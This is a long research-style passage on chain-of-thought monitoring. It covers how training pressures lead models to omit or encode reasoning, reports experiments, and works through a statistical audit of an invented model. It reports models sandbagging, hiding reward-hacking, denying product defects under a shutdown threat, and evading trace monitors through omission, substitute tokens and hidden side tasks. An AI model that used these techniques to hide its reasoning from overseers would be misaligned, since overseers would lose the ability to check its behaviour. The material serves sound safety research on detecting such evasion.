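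Greater control makes it easier for a model to leave things out on purpose. In one test, OpenAI told models to deliberately get multiple-choice questions on dangerous subjects wrong and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target. The trace monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When the prompt did mention the monitor, the monitor caught substantially fewer, even though nobody had told Astra to evade it. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still caught every attack.

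*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, evades trace monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. GPT-6 Astra could already evade trace monitors by writing less, so the improvement isn't by itself evidence of encoded reasoning.

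## Which training pressures produce omission and which produce encoding

Training can make a reasoning trace less informative even when nobody intends it to. A developer might penalise certain words, limit the length of traces or score only the final answers, and training then reinforces whatever changes raise the model's reward. Leaving information out of the trace is often enough to raise it, while encoding the information helps only in a narrower set of cases.

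Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and loses λ points if its trace openly states a particular intermediate result. Let a_t be its accuracy when the text contains the result in some form, and a_f its accuracy when filler takes the result's place. The average rewards are

$$\text{stating it: } a_t - \lambda, \qquad \text{omitting it: } a_f, \qquad \text{encoding it: } a_t.$$

The last figure assumes that the code works perfectly and is never penalized. If the model can work out the result without writing it, a_t and a_f are equal, and encoding earns no more reward than omission. For the warehouse model whose accuracy fell from 95% to 50% without its full trace, encoding would earn 0.95 and omission 0.50. With a penalty of 0.2, stating the result would earn 0.75, so this model would do worse by omitting it. With a penalty of 0.6, stating it would earn only 0.35, so omission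 would be better unless the model finds a code.

This comparison shows what training would reward. Whether models find codes is a matter for experiment.

### Penalties on talk of cheating

When a model writes in its trace that it plans to cheat, for example by passing a program's tests without solving the problem, a developer may be tempted to penalise it for stating the plan. Baker and colleagues tried this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) by making a monitor's verdict on the trace part of the reward. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), this improved task performance and somewhat reduced the cheating, but it could also lead models to keep cheating without writing about it.

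Skaf and colleagues point out that this result doesn't demonstrate encoding, because nobody showed that the remaining text held information the models needed. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* adds that the cheats in that experiment don't seem to have required written reasoning. If so, a_t and a_f were about equal, and the models could drop the incriminating sentences without performing worse.

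A smaller model gives a more extreme case. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write short Python programs that passed the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its trace. They then picked a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that often cheated and hid it. It cheated on 86.3% of problems. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating attempts, a lower rate than the 2.9% for honest attempts. Because the researchers chose the checkpoint for its concealment, these figures show how bad the outcome can get but don't measure how often it occurs. Cheating on a short program takes little planning, so omission is the simplest explanation here too.

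Traces can become less revealing even if no monitor affects the reward. Haskins and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that reads traces and a threat to shut the model down if it was caught. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning. When Anwar and colleagues reproduced this training, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations where the product had one, up from 0.7% before training. The monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials.

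### Banned words that carry the calculation

Skaf and colleagues chose tasks in which the penalised words normally helped the models reach the answer. They rewarded correct answers, subtracted a penalty for forbidden strings in the trace, and never told the models to use a code.

In the first task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers. When the researchers banned the asterisk, it wrote "times". When they banned "times" and several similar strings, it switched to the typesetting command for a raised dot. After they banned about 70 symbols and synonyms, it used a different Unicode asterisk that wasn't on the list. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* also reports that, on a puzzle with invented nouns, the model got around a ban on "tumpus" by writing "tumpsus".

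The coin task left less room for synonyms because the bans eventually covered "Heads", "Tails" and their initials. In the successful runs, the model ended up using pairs of letters such as R and L. To check that it was relying on these letters, the researchers began its trace with the same letter for the first flip in every problem. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, but stayed at 98% when they supplied only the label "Flip 1:".

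A fixed letter should be wrong about half the time, so a model that always followed it would score about 50%. The model scored 55.5%. If it was still 98% accurate when the letter was right, it must have been correct in about 13% of the cases where the letter was wrong. The letters therefore strongly influenced the answer but didn't completely determine it.

In the third task, the model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed. The penalty applied to characters' names, and the test stories included names that had never appeared in training. The model soon began replacing names from training and new names alike with nicknames, initials, Chinese characters or, in some traces, "Raz". Its task score fell when the names first disappeared and recovered as the substitutes spread, which suggests the substitutes helped.

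This is good evidence that the substitution generalised, but weaker evidence that the new names carried the reasoning, because the researchers report the fixed-letter check only for the coin task. The model already did reasonably well on the story task before training. Some of the sample traces are also muddled, and one includes the question of whether "Mixology", the subject of the story, is a person.

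A prompt can accidentally suggest a code to a model. Early prompts in this work asked for the final answer in lower case, and the model began writing names in lower case too, which evaded the penalty. The researchers removed the instruction because they wanted to study codes that came from the reward alone.

### When a substitute is still readable

A commenter on *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* objected to calling these results steganography because the model has no secret key, so a monitor could in principle work out the code. In runs where the model wrote S and D, the letters might just mean "same" and "different", and a monitor running the same model might understand them.

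The letters meet Skaf and colleagues' definition because their string search misses them. But the definition covers results that affect a human reader very differently. A trace with "times" in place of an asterisk is as informative as before. The letters R and L look odd, so they are closer to ciphered reasoning than to encoded reasoning. None of the three tasks produced a trace that an attentive reader would mistake for a complete account of something else.

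The multiplication runs are still a warning, because each time the list of banned strings grew, the model switched to the closest string not on it. A monitor that understood every readable substitute would leave the model only unreadable ones. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* predicts that penalizing one subject may produce new vocabulary for it, while penalizing anything suspicious or incomprehensible may push the model towards hiding its thoughts in normal prose. Skaf and colleagues used only string searches, so their experiments can't test the second prediction.

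### Penalties on the output alone

Some developers try to protect traces by scoring only what comes after them. This protects traces less than it seems to, because a penalty on the output can also affect the trace. *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) documents the problem, and the roadmap describes two ways it can happen.

Training that scores only the output can still change the trace, and one reason is that the trace influences the output. Suppose a model mentions cheating in its output 80% of the time when it has written about it in the trace, and 10% of the time when it hasn't. If training deducts one point for each mention in the output, the average penalty is 0.8 points when the trace mentions cheating and 0.1 when it doesn't. Training therefore favours leaving the cheating out of the trace by 0.7 points.

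The other way is through shared weights. The same network writes the trace and the answer, so an adjustment that makes it less likely to discuss cheating in one can have the same effect in the other. Using a separate model for each would prevent this, but not the first effect.

Models again reportedly stop discussing the behaviour but continue it. According to Anwar and colleagues, Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that the concealment can extend to tasks outside the training. It is unclear whether this pressure could produce encoding. In principle it acts like a smaller λ, so it would favour a code only where the model needed the text, and even there it would discourage open reasoning less than a direct penalty does.

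### Limits on length

Long traces take time and cost money, which gives developers a reason to reward short ones. The Russian business publication Инк, reporting on OpenAI's research, notes that a small model with a long trace can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation.

The usual worry is that English is an inefficient way to reason, so pressure for brevity will push models towards a condensed language that people can no longer follow. The roadmap describes this drift, which would be ciphered reasoning.

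A length penalty works against encoding in ordinary prose, because the model has to write the innocent text as well as the hidden content. At the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured after paraphrasing, hiding ten shell-game positions takes roughly 1,300 words, whereas stating them takes ten digits. A code that didn't have to survive paraphrasing could be denser, but the innocent text would still add length. A model under pressure to be brief would do better to skip the steps it can do internally and abbreviate the rest.

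Anwar and colleagues measured the effect of moderate pressure by training GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions with a length penalty. A judge model rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained all the reasoning needed for the answer) and for legibility. A trace's monitorability score is the square root of the product of the two ratings.

| Test questions | Before training | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
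|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| Competition mathematics | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On the science questions, the average trace shrank from about 71 sentences to 24, while the average score fell by only 8%. The score also implies that the model hadn't invented a language the judge couldn't follow. Neither rating in the formula can exceed 4, so an average score of 3.48 requires an average legibility of at least 3.48²/4, or about 3.0.

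The judge can't distinguish omission from encoding, because a step hidden in the wording lowers coverage just as a missing step does. It helps a little that the researchers also measured how often passages changed the probability of the final answer by at least 10 percentage points. If the shorter traces had encoded the same reasoning in less text, such passages should have become more frequent relative to length. Their density instead fell slightly, from 29.0% to 26.4%, which is well within the margin of error. The evidence therefore favours ordinary omission, at least for 200 training steps with this penalty. Much harsher compression could have a different effect.

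### Rewards for correct answers alone

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warned that traces could drift away from legible English even if training rewarded only correct answers.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what happened to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 reasoning tasks. For one measure, they cut each trace off after every token and asked for an answer. If p_k is the probability of the final answer after k tokens, and p_T the probability after the whole trace of T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is

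$$\text{CIR} \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(p_k,\; p_T\big),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures the distance between the two probabilities. The result is zero if the model is as committed to its answer at the start of the trace as at the end. For the other measure, which they call sufficiency, they removed the answer from the trace and gave the rest to a second model. A trace is sufficient if the second model reaches the same answer whether or not it also sees the question.

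Training raised accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix task, for example, the model got better while its traces shrank to vague plans. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. The researchers also trained the model to answer without any trace. On the tasks where both measures ended up low, this worked about as well as training with a trace, or better, so the model didn't need the trace for those tasks.

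Encoded reasoning would instead show high causal importance and low sufficiency, because the model would depend on text that another reader couldn't use. This pattern wouldn't prove encoding, though, because a trace such as "add the second number to the third" is readable next to the question but fails the sufficiency test when the question is removed.

### Why training rarely finds a code by chance

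Encoding needs two habits that are worthless separately: the model must write the code, and it must read it back. In the warehouse example, suppose that the model uses a bulleted list with probability ½ + a when it has settled on the coast and ½ − a when it has settled on an inland site. A later pass answers "coast" with probability ½ + b after bullets and ½ − b after numbers. If that pass has no other way to choose between coast and inland, it will be right with probability

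$$\left(\tfrac12 + a\right)\left(\tfrac12 + b\right) + \left(\tfrac12 - a\right)\left(\tfrac12 - b\right) \;=\; \tfrac12 + 2ab.$$

At a = b = 0, a small change in either habit alone does not improve accuracy. Even with a and b both at 0.05, accuracy is only 50.5%, an improvement that could easily be lost in the random variation of training. Once both habits are strong, each reinforces the other, and accuracy approaches 100%.

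This would explain the plateaus in the coin task. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* reports that only one of the three final runs learned to evade the penalty while solving the task, despite settings chosen to encourage variety. Rewards often stayed flat and then rose sharply. Some runs remained stuck even though the model was already writing "H" and "T" and had to change only one letter to get a higher reward. The model learned quickly and reliably when a prompt told it to write "Sun" and "Moon", and adding finished examples of a working code to the training batches also sped up learning. Both interventions move a and b away from zero.

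It also explains why the multiplication model kept finding synonyms. Later passes already understood "times", so the model only had to write it.

Trace U is more worrying in this respect because its list style already follows coast and inland by habit, so a is 0.5 and accuracy is ½ + b. Any tendency to read the list earns a reward at once, provided that the model can't easily work out the site again from the orders. Training could then turn an unused correlation into a code without the model having to learn to write and read it at the same time. No experiment has shown this in a reasoning trace, but the possibility is a reason to note such correlations even when the model doesn't use them.

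The small-model study doesn't show how likely a larger model is to find a code. A few quick runs with 7 billion parameters looked much like those with 3 billion, but leading developers train far larger models on many more attempts. They also often penalise a model during reinforcement learning for departing from its earlier behaviour. The roadmap notes that this discourages a visible new language but might make steganography more likely, because the penalty wouldn't catch a hidden meaning in conventional prose. A model that understood its situation might also try out codes deliberately, rather than having to find one by chance. The roadmap reported no known case of a model doing this without instructions.

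### Models that exchange messages

When one model writes in code for another, the second model must be able to decode it. Mathew and colleagues studied this in *Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), which Skaf and colleagues summarise as showing that pressure from the environment can lead groups of models to develop and use steganography spontaneously. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, two models with enough training could keep colluding even though a paraphraser rewrote their messages.

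These are hidden messages that one model passes to another, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a single model will encode reasoning in its trace for its own later use. The two cases are more alike when a model runs out of context and leaves notes for a fresh copy of itself. If those notes hide partial results and the next copy continues the calculation from them, the copies together are doing encoded reasoning, even though each one only has to pass on a message. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* expects developers to include more such exchanges in training.

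Freezing one of the two models, so that training doesn't change it, can also prevent codes. The frozen model can't learn a new code, so the other model has to write text that the frozen one can already interpret.

### Rewards for informative traces

Developers can also counteract these pressures. Yu and colleagues restored both of their measures by first training the model on a small set of good written solutions, or by adding the measures to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy.

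Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for making the model's own output more predictable. They sample several traces and outputs for each prompt, then compare the probability of an output after its own trace with its average probability after all the traces. If the warehouse model's probability of answering "coast" is 1 after one trace and 0.5 on average, the reward for that trace is one bit.

This reward is the same whether a trace uses bullets to mean "coast" or says "coast". The researchers therefore also penalise changes in what the model outputs after a given trace. Writing "coast" incurs no penalty because the word already leads to a coastal answer, but giving bullets a new meaning is penalised because it changes how the model responds to them.

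Applying this training to the Qwen model that hid its cheating reduced the cheating rate from 86.3% to 26.6% and raised the monitor's detection rate from 1.4% to 37.4%. Without the penalty, detection reached 54.5%, but the false accusation rate was 20.1%, compared with 3.9% with it. In the product-defect experiment, the full method reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained.

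The monitors were separate models that had not been trained to read any encoding, so at least part of the added information was readable. The result also supports the idea that the earlier training had mostly caused omission. But much of the improvement came from models behaving better rather than describing bad behaviour more openly. The researchers also created all these failures deliberately.

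### Training that makes traces easier to control

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that controllability, a model's ability to shape its trace on request, decreased with additional training after the base model. But its November study found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's November study, controllability rose during reinforcement learning in Astra-class models, and models trained on the traces of a more controllable teacher became more controllable themselves.

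The second finding means that a developer can pass on the effect of a training pressure without applying the pressure again. But OpenAI acknowledges that a model's control over its trace is only an indirect sign of danger. Инк reports that in some of its tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Yong and colleagues tested the connection by training a model to be controllable. They took 15,000 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-20b had solved and had GPT-5.5 rewrite each trace in the voice of a different character, such as a patient Sherlock Holmes or a deadpan rail scheduler. They then trained the model on the rewritten traces, which contained no examples of evading a monitor. The model became better at following quite different instructions about its trace, such as avoiding a given word.

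They then gave it pairs of tasks. In one, the main task was to add the numbers from 1 to 100, and the side task was to copy a secret phrase into a file. The monitor saw the main task and the trace, and had to detect the side task. The score multiplies the share of completed side tasks that the monitor caught by the share of innocent runs that it cleared. Across the tests, the original model scored 0.94. The controllable model scored 0.68 without an instruction to hide the side task and 0.22 with one. If the monitor cleared 95% of innocent runs, these scores mean it caught about 99%, 72% and 23% of the completed side tasks.

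The controllable model wrote shorter traces, but the gap remained when the researchers compared traces of similar length. In the example with the secret phrase, the model's trace covers the sum and the output format but never mentions the phrase, which the model then copies correctly. The phrase stays in the prompt, like a planted hint, and the model can read it there, so there is no reason to suspect that the trace encodes it.

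The result depended on whether the side task needed written reasoning. The model's score was 0.16 below the original model's on physics questions that it could sometimes answer without a trace, but the difference was only 0.07 on questions that it had failed in all 20 attempts without a trace. When the side task was a hard programming problem, the traces remained highly revealing even when the model was told to hide the task. Encoding would have helped the model most on these hard tasks, if it had learned to encode.

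The omissions were also easy to reverse. When a prompt asked the model to reason openly about the side task, its traces revealed more in most tests, which suggests that training had made the model less likely to mention the task but still able to. Yong and colleagues don't know why rewriting mathematics in different voices caused the omissions, and they haven't tested whether reinforcement learning would cause them too.

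### What a developer can record

Someone with only the finished model can't see which of these pressures shaped it, but the developer can. A fairly short record of those pressures would make it much easier to judge whether a missing step was left out or may be encoded in the text.

| Record of training | What it helps an observer judge |
|---|---|
| Every reward that depended on the trace, including accidental ones, with the rules of the monitor | whether open reasoning was costly, and what a substitute had to evade |
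| How often the model mentioned the penalised behaviour, and how often it engaged in it, at each checkpoint | whether the behaviour stopped or only the mentions |
| Penalties on the output, and whether the same network wrote the trace | the likelihood of spillover |
| Length penalties and typical trace lengths over time | how strongly training rewarded leaving out steps |
| Accuracy with the trace, with filler and with no trace, for the kinds of task in training | whether encoding could have earned anything |
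| The models whose traces served as training data | whether the model could have inherited habits or control from a teacher |
| Messages between models in training, and which models were frozen | whether a shared code could have developed |
| Models or training runs that the developer discarded because of what a monitor found | how far the developer selected for traces that pass inspection |

The last row matters even if no reward ever depended on a trace. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of them have a dangerous tendency, and a monitor detects it in 50 of those 100. If the developer discards the 50 it detects, 950 versions remain, and 50 of them are dangerous. The share of dangerous versions has fallen from 10% to about 5%, but every remaining dangerous version evades the monitor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* warns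 that repeatedly fixing whatever a monitor finds has this effect.

A record of training pressures should include accidental ones. OpenAI disclosed that it had mistakenly scored reasoning traces while training several released models, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have caused. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made that assessment without the disclosure.

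Some of this information is already available or obtainable. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates how well monitors can read its models during training and before release. OpenAI has also published how the perplexity of its base models relates to what the models can do without a reasoning trace, and draganover calls on all leading developers to do the same.

Saved checkpoints would be at least as useful as published figures. A checkpoint from just before a penalty took effect is well suited to be the outside reader when measuring the steganographic gap, because it closely resembles the final model but could not have learned a code from that penalty. The checkpoint is usually somewhat less capable than the final model, which can create a gap by itself. A developer could correct for this by training a second copy from the same checkpoint for equally long without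 the penalty. If the two copies solve the tasks equally well but only the penalised copy can read the traces it writes, the penalty is the likely cause.

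## A worked audit with numbers

Corvus and its scores are invented. Corvus is a language model that solves 40% of a set of problems when it must answer at once and 90% when it writes a trace first. The auditor has 1,500 problems for each condition, the same number as in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* The auditor also knows that a professor's opinion in the prompt sways Corvus's answers, even though none of its traces mentions such an opinion.

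### What each explanation predicts

The trace could be a lossy summary, encoded reasoning or filler computation, or it could pass on the professor's opinion as a public but unstated cue. In an ideal case, the tests would come out like this:

| Test | Lossy summary | Encoded reasoning | Filler computation | Public but unstated cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a mention of the cue | may be missing | missing | missing | missing |
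| Remove the trace | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy falls |
| Replace the trace with filler | accuracy falls | accuracy falls | accuracy holds | accuracy falls |
| Corrupt a stated value | answer follows the error | answer may not change | no change | answer follows the error |
| Paraphrase the trace | accuracy holds | accuracy falls | accuracy holds | accuracy holds |
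| Paste the trace into a prompt without the cue | no shift towards the cue | shift, if the code carries the cue | no shift | shift |
| Compare the writer with an outsider | no gap | gap | no gap | no gap |
| Swap one surface feature and read the internal states | no change | hidden value changes | no change | no change |

The first row shows that all four explanations allow for the professor's absence from the trace, so that absence does little to tell them apart. The 50-point gain from writing a trace doesn't tell them apart either. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length is a better test. Suppose Corvus scores 42% with filler, 2 points above its no-trace baseline, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Extra room to compute then explains at most 5 or 6 of the 50 points.

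Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, drew up a similar table for three tests: removing the trace, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with reasoning from an unrelated task. They then trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter open model to show one fault each on three kinds of puzzle. Each test detected its intended fault, but on one puzzle the paraphrase signal was clearest early in training and faded later. Their "encoded" copies used a codebook to replace numbers and key words, which a reader would probably notice, so the result is better evidence about ciphered reasoning than about reasoning encoded in readable text.

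Their scores also need care. If p is the probability of the model's answer after the original trace and p′ the probability after a paraphrase, the paraphrase score is

$$\frac{\ln p' - \ln p}{-(\ln p' + \ln p)}.$$

A score of zero means no effect, and −1 is the worst possible. A fall from 90% to 78% gives −0.40, but a fall from 99.9% to 99% gives −0.82, so small changes look large when the model is nearly certain. The auditor of Corvus uses plain accuracy instead.

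### Case one: accuracy falls to 89%

The auditor removes the final answer from each trace so that Corvus can't copy it, has another model paraphrase the rest, and asks Corvus to answer from the paraphrase. Suppose Corvus scores 90% with the original wording and 89% with the paraphrase.

The 1-point fall could be chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for checking. The standard error is roughly how far a measured difference would typically stray from the true one if the auditor drew new problems. For two accuracies measured on separate sets of 1,500 problems, it is

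$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{1500} + \frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{1500}} \approx 0.011,$$

or about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 2.2 points, so the true effect of paraphrasing could be anything from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.2.

By Roger's bounding argument, encoding contributes at most five times the loss if the paraphraser breaks at least a fifth of any code. The auditor should apply this bound to the upper end of the interval, 3.2 points, rather than to the measured 1 point. Encoding could then account for up to 16 of the 50 points that Corvus gains from its trace. The result is consistent with a lossy summary but doesn't rule out some encoding.

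The bound still assumes that accuracy falls in proportion to the damage to the code, which is doubtful. The factor of five is just as doubtful, because it depends on how much of the code the paraphraser removes. The mild paraphraser that Anwar and colleagues tested removed only about 8% of their list-style code, which would raise the bound to 3.2/0.08, or 40 points out of 50. It removed none of the code in the headings, and with that figure there is no bound.

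More problems would help with chance, though not with either assumption. To bring the bound down from 16 points to 10, the upper end of the interval has to drop to 2 points. If the measured loss stays at 1 point, the margin must shrink to 1 point as well, which takes

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times (0.0900 + 0.0979)}{0.01^2} \approx 7{,}200$$

problems per condition. Even an unlimited supply couldn't push the bound below 5 points, because five times the measured loss is already 5.

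Using the same problems in both conditions and comparing the results one problem at a time makes the estimate more precise without adding problems. Suppose Corvus solves 78 of the 1,500 only with the original wording and 63 only with the paraphrase. The difference is still 15 problems, or 1 point, but the problems that came out the same both ways no longer add noise. The standard error drops to about 0.8 points and the bound to about 13. A margin of error of 1 point now needs about 3,600 problems. Reliably detecting a true loss of 1 point takes more problems. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 7,400, even with this pairing.

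The auditor can also have Corvus answer each problem several times and average the results. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one cuts the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also reports that combining pairing with averaging can considerably reduce the smallest detectable difference.

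All of this assumes the problems are independent. If the 1,500 were 150 templates with ten sets of numbers each, Corvus would tend to get all ten versions of a template right or all ten wrong. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Tripling the standard error here would widen the original margin to 6.6 points and raise the bound to 38.

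### Case two: accuracy falls to 78%

Now suppose the paraphrase lowers accuracy to 78%. The fall is 12 points, give or take 2.6, so chance no longer plausibly explains it. The bounding argument doesn't help here, because five times 12 is more than the whole 50-point gain. The paraphraser may have damaged the content of the traces, the unfamiliar style may have made Corvus less accurate, or the rewording may have destroyed a code.

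The first control is to run the same paraphraser on traces that contain no encoded reasoning. Searching for such traces would be circular, so the auditor can have an ordinary computer program write worked solutions from a fixed template, which leaves no choice of wording that could hide a result. Corvus then answers from the original solutions and from the paraphrased ones.

If its accuracy falls by 11 points here too, from 90% to 79%, damaged content explains all but about 1 point (plus or minus 3.6). If it falls by 3 points, as it did when Anwar and colleagues ran their aggressive paraphraser on code-free summaries, about 9 points (plus or minus 3.5) remain unexplained. The comparison is imperfect because a tidy template may be easier to paraphrase accurately than Corvus's rambling text.

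This control is also weak evidence about distraction, because Corvus didn't write the template solutions, so paraphrasing them doesn't remove a familiar style. Most of the remaining 9 points could come from an effect like the 7-point loss Roger saw when Claude merely divided its reasoning into blocks.

The second control is to give both versions of each trace to an outsider of similar ability. Suppose the outsider also scores 40% without a trace. Corvus gains 50 points from the original traces. If the outsider gains 49, the steganographic gap is 1 point, or 1 − 49/50 = 0.02 after normalising. If it gains 37, the gap is 13 points, or 0.26. With four accuracies each measured on 1,500 separate problems, the margin of error on each gap is a little over 4 points, so only the 13-point gap is clearly different from zero.

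After paraphrasing, Corvus's own gain is 78 − 40 = 38 points. What the outsider gains from the same paraphrases separates the explanations further:

| Outsider's gain, original traces | Outsider's gain, paraphrases | Gap before | Gap after | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 37 | 1 | 1 | the paraphraser damaged the content |
| 49 | 49 | 1 | −11 | the new style distracted Corvus |
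| 37 | 37 | 13 | 1 | rewording removed a private advantage |
| 37 | 25 | 13 | 13 | damaged content, plus a private advantage that survives rewording |

The third row shows what encoded reasoning should look like. Anwar and colleagues found a similar pattern with two of their planted codes. Aggressive paraphrasing cut the gap from 52 points to 13 when the code was in the headings, and from 34 to 8 when it was in the list style. When the code was whether the same facts were interpreted favourably or unfavourably, the gap barely changed (28 before, 30 after), which matches the persistent gap in the fourth row. When the code was the choice between "employment" and "job", which the paraphraser probably tended to swap, the gap went from 28 to −32. A negative gap after paraphrasing therefore points to distraction only if there was hardly any gap before.

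A gap of 13 points could still come from a weak outsider, which the auditor can check using the template solutions. An outsider as capable as Corvus should gain as much from them as Corvus does. If the outsider also falls 13 points short with the templates, the gap in Corvus's own traces is not evidence of a code. The auditor should also try stronger outsiders and let them reason for longer.

So far the readers have only had to solve the problems, which doesn't test whether the trace carries the professor's opinion. To test this, the auditor can remove the opinion from the prompt, show both readers the trace, and ask which option the professor favoured. If both can tell equally well, the cue is public, even if the trace never mentions it. If only Corvus can tell, the trace may encode the cue. If neither can, the opinion probably influenced the answer directly from the prompt, although Corvus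 may also be underperforming on the question.

### How the starting probability changes the verdict

Suppose the claim at issue is that encoding accounts for at least 10 of Corvus's 50 points. (The claim that there is some encoding, however slight, would be almost impossible to test.) Bayes' rule combines the evidence with how likely the claim was beforehand:

$$\text{odds after} \;=\; \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{encoding})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{no such encoding})}.$$

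The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no help.

The starting odds depend on Corvus's training and abilities. Schulz and colleagues list three possible reasons nobody has yet observed encoded reasoning in a production model: training rarely rewards hiding it, models have limited control over their traces, and the skill may be hard to learn.

If all three reasons hold for Corvus, an auditor might start at 1%. If its developer penalised steps that it needed, and it also passed tests of hidden calculation, 20% might be more reasonable. Both figures are guesses, but they show how much depends on the start:

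| Result | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: accuracy falls to 89% | 0.7 | 0.7% | 15% |
| Case two: outsider gains 49 points | 0.2 | 0.2% | 5% |
| Case two: outsider gains 37 points, and the gap closes after paraphrasing | 10 | 9% | 71% |

The ratio for case one is partly based on data. With the mild paraphraser, four of the six codes that Anwar and colleagues planted lost no more than 4 points of accuracy. If a code in Corvus's traces were like theirs, the probability of a small fall would be about 4/6, compared with perhaps 0.95 if there were no code. The ratio is 0.67/0.95, or about 0.7, so the small fall in case one is only weak evidence that there is no code. The ratio would be much lower for a paraphraser shown to remove nearly all planted codes. Six codes is a very small sample, and the other two ratios in the table are only judgements.

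In the third row, the same measurements make encoding unlikely for one training history and probable for the other. Two auditors who disagree about the training can't resolve that disagreement by rereading the test results, so they should publish the likelihood ratio separately and let readers apply their own prior probability of encoding.

Multiplying ratios from several tests is valid only if the tests can't fail for the same reason. The paraphrase test and the reader comparison both use Corvus's accuracy with the original traces, and a damaged paraphrase affects both, so they count as one result in the table. Swapping a suspected feature, such as list style, is a more independent test because it needs no paraphraser or outside reader. If that test also had a ratio of 10, the figures in the third row would rise to about 50% and 96%.

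Depending on the results, the auditor could return one of these verdicts:

- The traces fit a lossy summary, and encoding contributes at most a stated number of points. The verdict should give the assumed strength of the paraphraser along with the number.
- The model mainly uses the extra room to compute. This needs accuracy with filler to come close to accuracy with the trace, which it doesn't for Corvus.
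- An unstated cue affects the answers through text that any capable reader can interpret.
- Encoding is likely. The model has a private advantage that disappears with rewording, the controls don't reproduce it, and the verdict holds across reasonable starting probabilities.
- Encoding is present. The auditor has found the rule, and changing the wording according to that rule changes the answers as predicted.
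- Undetermined. This is the right verdict if the auditor has no outsider of similar ability, if the interval is too wide to exclude a worrying amount of encoding, or if the answer depends on a training history that the developer hasn't disclosed. Without that history, it is also the right verdict for case two when the outsider gains 37 points.
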